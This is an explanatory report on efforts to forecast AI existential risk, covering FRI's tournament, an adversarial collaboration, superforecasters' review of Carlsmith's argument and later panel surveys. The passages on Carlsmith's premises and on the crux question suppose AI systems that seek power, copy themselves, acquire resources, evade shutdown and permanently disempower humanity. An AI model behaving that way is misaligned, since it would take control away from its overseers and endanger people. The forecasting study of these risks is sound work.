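Participants gave similar accounts in comments on the announcement. One spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast, then waited so long for replies that they no longer remembered the details well. They described their teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames", and many of the teammates' notes seemed hasty to them. Another had wanted to arrange calls to understand disagreements fully, and doubted that comment threads suited such complicated subjects. So the XPT is weak evidence that the two sides could not persuade each other under better conditions. *Results from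 an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a more structured debate that FRI tried in 2023.

The groups agreed more about what to do. FRI asked them to divide an extra $10,000, and then the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time, even though the superforecasters' estimates of AI risk were low. FRI also asked them to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was spending anything on catastrophic risks. AI again got the largest share, except in the final survey, when the superforecasters gave more to nuclear risk. They may have thought that nuclear risk deserved more money overall, but that AI was more neglected.

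### Whom to believe

The superforecasters were better at predicting others' views, which the tournament tested through reciprocal scoring, and within both groups the people who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts. The experts' figure was lower than that for superforecasters as a whole, but it came from only five people. If predicting others' views is a sign of good judgement, these results favour the lower estimates.

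But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, since they were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so they may have known what their colleagues thought. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, so those whose views are close to the group's average predict it better, even if that average is wrong.

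Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, gives the superforecasters about a three in four chance of being closer to the truth than the experts. Clancy was writing about biological risks, but two of the arguments also apply to AI. One is based on the reciprocal scores, and the other is that people worried about AI also tended to worry about unrelated dangers. The third of participants most concerned about AI gave a 0.14% chance of a natural catastrophe, such as an asteroid impact, by 2100, while the least concerned third gave 0.01%. Pessimists may be drawn to careers studying catastrophe, but it is hard to see why optimists would be drawn to forecasting tournaments, where excessive optimism loses them points.

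That is a plausible reason to discount the experts somewhat, but it doesn't explain the whole gap. On extinction from natural causes, experts and superforecasters gave almost the same median, about 0.004%. If general pessimism were the main cause, the experts' median should have been higher there too.

Clancy's remaining argument is about track records, for which the evidence is limited. In one study, superforecasters were better than academics at estimating ranges for the effects of development programmes, but no better at single best guesses. In another, biosecurity specialists and futurists gave probabilities of biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. The midpoints added up to 2.75 expected attacks, and one occurred. Even if 2.75 had been the right expectation, the chance of one attack or none would have been roughly one in four.

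*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) offers a psychological explanation for the participants' failure to converge. If they had weighed the evidence impartially, their forecasts should have moved closer together. They behaved more like people looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially on distant questions, where they would not soon be proved wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and overestimated how worried other people were.

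The second finding is more informative. Someone who thinks AI is harmless now but will become dangerous as it improves would also give extreme long-term forecasts and ordinary short-term ones. The sceptics did not change their forecasts much either, so the tendency to look for confirmation may not be limited to one side.

Another reason for caution is that some participants may have known little about AI. Scott Alexander, reviewing the results in July 2023, suspected that many had never properly encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that some "AI experts" might work on something like robot arms. If so, a few months of discussion among dozens of other questions would not make up for that. One reader replied that the arguments are simple enough for a child to follow. Participants on both sides also criticised each other. One sceptic thought most of the worried camp had only a superficial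 understanding of machine learning, while a participant who put AI extinction at 22% suspected that people treated Ord's 10%, which the question documents mentioned, as the highest estimate they could respectably give. A biology expert admitted to following the other forecasts on AI, having little to add.

The superforecasters had built their record on short-range questions, and other forecasters with good records disagreed with them. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a highly regarded forecasting group, gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, using a definition based on a demanding Turing test. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, FRI later found no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their risk estimates.

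The experts were not a representative sample either. They had volunteered for four months of work on existential risk, and 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That probably raised their estimates, since the movement takes AI risk seriously. But self-selection can also work the other way. Karger suggests that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part, and three superforecasters declined because they thought the risks too small to be worth forecasting. The experts' estimates of total extinction risk also roughly matched those in earlier surveys of experts, so an unusual sample is less likely to explain them.

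The Unjournal (2024), which publishes open evaluations of research, reviewed FRI's report. In a later AI-assisted comparison, The Unjournal found that the journal version did not adopt several major suggestions, including a request for more statistical measures and inference.

### Percentages and odds

FRI also put the extinction questions to several hundred members of the public. Their median for AI extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' and the experts'. FRI then asked the same people again, this time for odds, and showed them a list of eight or ten events of known probability, some of them very rare. The new median was one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower than the first.

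People who think in percentages may treat 1% or 2% as the smallest sensible answer, and so overstate risks they consider remote. Karger recalled Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, saying she was optimistic about AI and putting the chance of extinction at about 15%. The odds version may have led people to give estimates that were too low. When FRI removed the rarest events from the list, several respondents chose the lowest probability that remained. The experiment also changed the format and the examples together, so it can't show which mattered more.

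FRI had not tried this on the experts or superforecasters by the time of Karger's interview. They are probably less suggestible, since superforecasters are used to working with probabilities and most of the experts already had views on the subject. Both groups were also able to give very small probabilities, such as 0.004% for natural extinction. But they could use the geological record to estimate the risk from asteroids and volcanoes. They had no such record for AI, so the way FRI asked the question may have influenced them more.

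## Attempts to settle the disagreement, 2023 to 2026

In April and May 2023, just after the release of GPT-4, FRI tried again to find out why people disagreed so much about the dangers of AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to establish where they differ. FRI recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI risk, choosing them because they disagreed strongly. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

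The format avoided some of the XPT's weaknesses. Participants had eight weeks to discuss a single subject, by video as well as in writing. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation for what followed.

The sceptics and the concerned group forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with world output below $1 trillion a year or fewer than a million people alive. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after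 GPT-4, so the sceptics were responsible for little of that group's drop.

### What divided the two groups

Both groups thought powerful AI was likely by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would by then outperform human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about what would happen next. FRI asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

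Some sceptics thought that AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that many uncommon tasks would still require people. As in the XPT, sceptics also doubted that AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, that it could easily kill everyone, and that society would fail to respond.

The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. Part of the disagreement about 2100 seems to be about speed. But this question also covered more kinds of harm than the one about 2100, so the forecasts don't show how much the longer period narrowed the gap. Many participants said they had little confidence in such distant forecasts.

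The groups also started from different base rates. The sceptics used how slowly the world usually changes, and the concerned group used the extinction of large mammals when humans arrived. Concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics wanted evidence of an AI system doing something dangerous.

Several sceptics objected to the idea that they were unworried. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another argued that governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying just as they would to a 25% chance. On that view, the two sides could support similar policies despite their different forecasts, although the sceptics' median was well below 1%.

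### The search for a crux

FRI asked participants to look for cruxes, mostly questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. FRI illustrates a fairly good crux with a concerned participant whose forecast for 2100 starts at 25%. This person sees a 20% chance of a certain event, which could be an advance in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Their forecast falls to 6.2% if the event happens and rises to 29.7% if it does not.

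The two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the participant's current forecast, and a fifth of 6.2 plus four-fifths of 29.7 is 25. Four times out of five, the participant would end up slightly more worried rather than much less worried. FRI estimates that such a question is roughly 5% to 10% as informative as knowing whether AI would cause the catastrophe. At least half the participants in each group had a question that informative.

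The question expected to narrow the disagreement most was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would become more worried if testers found these abilities, because they would have the demonstration they wanted, while the concerned group would be reassured if AI improved for years without showing them. FRI calculated that, for the median pair of opponents, the answer would reduce the expected gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

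Most other promising questions mattered mainly to one side. The concerned group's best cruxes were about alignment, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities were weak cruxes for both. Each group would also find it highly informative if its own peers changed their minds. FRI thinks this is probably because people trust their peers to react sensibly to new evidence, but it could not rule out conformity.

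### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI systems might seek power and permanently take control from humanity by 2070 if six premises were all true. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's winning team, had superforecasters review the argument and estimate how likely each premise was. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reported the results in October 2023. Twenty-one superforecasters had given their first answers separately in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released. They later discussed the questions as a team, others joined them, and the final figures date from May 2023.

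| Premise, assuming those above it are true | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, developers can afford to build highly capable AI that plans and understands strategy | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
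| They permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall forecast | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith on the first three premises. Multiplying their probabilities for these premises gives a 42% chance that people will have reason to build AI that is hard to make safe, compared with 21% for Carlsmith. Multiplying their probabilities for the last three gives 0.5%, compared with about 25% for Carlsmith. As in FRI's project, the superforecasters accepted that powerful AI was likely but expected people to keep control of it.

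The last premise is partly ethical, since it concerns how bad a future controlled by AI would be. Carlsmith considered this a reason not to defer to forecasters on that premise.

The superforecasters' overall figure of 1% is about five times the product of their six medians, 0.2%. Medians taken separately need not multiply to the median for the whole argument. People may also misjudge a long chain of conditions because they forget to assume that all the earlier ones are true. On a simpler question, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and, if it does, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. The project therefore produced several quite different numbers that could be quoted as "the superforecasters' estimate".

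The median of the separate reviews in September 2022 was 0.3%, so the overall estimate roughly tripled by May 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in between, which could explain the rise, but so could the change in membership and the team discussion.

Carlsmith moved only slightly towards the superforecasters, because their written arguments had not been very persuasive, their skill at long-range forecasting was unproven, and Carlsmith had already allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried. Carlsmith did accept that the superforecasters' lower estimates had to be a reason for less confidence in the argument, since higher ones would have been a reason for more.

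### Scoring the XPT

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved, so FRI could compare forecasts with outcomes. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The table gives the probabilities that, according to FRI, the groups had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. MATH is a set of competition math problems, MMLU is the set of multiple-choice exams used in Metaculus' general AI question, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

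| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

If the four outcomes were independent, the ratios in the last column would multiply to about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. Someone who had trusted both groups equally about the speed of AI progress would then have good reason to rely almost entirely on the experts.

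But the four outcomes are closely connected, because better language models raised scores on all of these tests. A forecaster who underestimated those models in 2022 would probably have been wrong four times for the same reason. If the four results are counted as one, the odds are about 3 to 1. The right figure is between 3 to 1 and 65 to 1, probably nearer the low end. It also applies only to the speed of progress, which the adversarial collaboration had found to be a poor guide to what either side would conclude about risk.

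Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. The most and least accurate groups in the XPT differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

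In both fields the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters, but they were closer to the truth only in AI. The AI experts may have understood something the superforecasters missed. They may also have shared specialists' general tendency to be optimistic about technology in their own field, which happened to make their AI forecasts more accurate.

Both groups beat educated members of the public, whose average accuracy would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of XPT participants. But individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

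The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-changing quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The rules are a demanding benchmark for short-range forecasts but a poor way to estimate the risk of a catastrophe.

Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with forecasters' estimates of the risks by 2100, so the scores gave no reason to prefer the worried forecasters over the unworried, or the reverse. There were only 38 questions, many of them not about AI, so a modest correlation could have gone undetected. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030.

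A different group did better on AI benchmarks over a shorter period. Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed forecasts for the end of 2025 by 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right about a test of machine-learning research. But they expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion.

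These forecasts covered only about a year, so they were easier than the XPT's. Group members who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. Again, short-range accuracy did little to settle a dispute about the longer term.

### How superforecasters' views have moved

In June 2025, FRI started a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to track changes in opinion and build a larger record of forecasts that could be scored. The panel launched with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists and policy researchers.

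FRI had to correct the wording of an early result. It had described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of panellists would eventually choose each description as the best match for what happened. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which FRI presented as the probability of that scenario. Critics pointed out in November 2025 that a share of votes is not a probability. For example, a forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. FRI changed its report to say that experts expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

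Critics also complained that even the "slow" scenario involved a lot of progress, with AI able to do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. An FRI researcher replied that panellists only had to choose the closest description, so people expecting less progress could still pick "slow". That is reasonable, but it means we can't tell from the result how many panellists expected much less.

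In October 2026, Todd, a member of the panel, compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, and experts somewhat less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, since developments they predicted within six months had typically taken six to 18 months. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

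Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so Todd had an interest in finding that progress was fast. But Todd also underestimated the pace of progress. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most predictions, and it reached 94% by September. Todd had assumed that progress would partly slow down again after speeding up in 2024. The comparison is informal and mostly covers benchmarks and revenue. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now.

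Superforecasters have since raised their estimates of AI's importance more than experts have. In FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), panellists rated AI's likely importance in 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's ten-point scale, which places credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which roughly halved the difference between the groups.

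The same survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

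Those dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree by 2100. Including it would move the superforecasters' median date for AGI somewhat later than 2047. In the XPT, their median for "advanced AI" was 2060. The people and the definitions are different, so the 13-year difference doesn't measure how far anyone changed their mind. But the new definition looks harder to meet than the XPT's list of tests, which makes the earlier date more striking.

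Superforecasters also expected faster progress than experts on METR's measure of the length of software tasks AI can complete, which is based on how long the tasks would take a human expert. Superforecasters thought AI would manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, while experts said 2030. Both groups expected AI to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that an Anthropic model had reached three hours and six minutes.

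FRI's next survey, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), asked about risk rather than timing. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe, as the XPT defined it, by 2100 if AI progress is slow until 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. These are close to the XPT's medians for superforecasters and AI experts, about 2% and 12%. Different expectations about the speed of progress could therefore produce a gap about as large as the one between those two groups, although the adversarial collaboration suggests that speed was only part of the dispute.

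Superforecasters are now more worried than experts about smaller disasters. They give a 70% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Superforecasters and experts both think critical infrastructure failures and cyberattacks are the most likely causes. Such an event would be far smaller than a catastrophe as the XPT defined it, which would kill about 800 million people at today's population.
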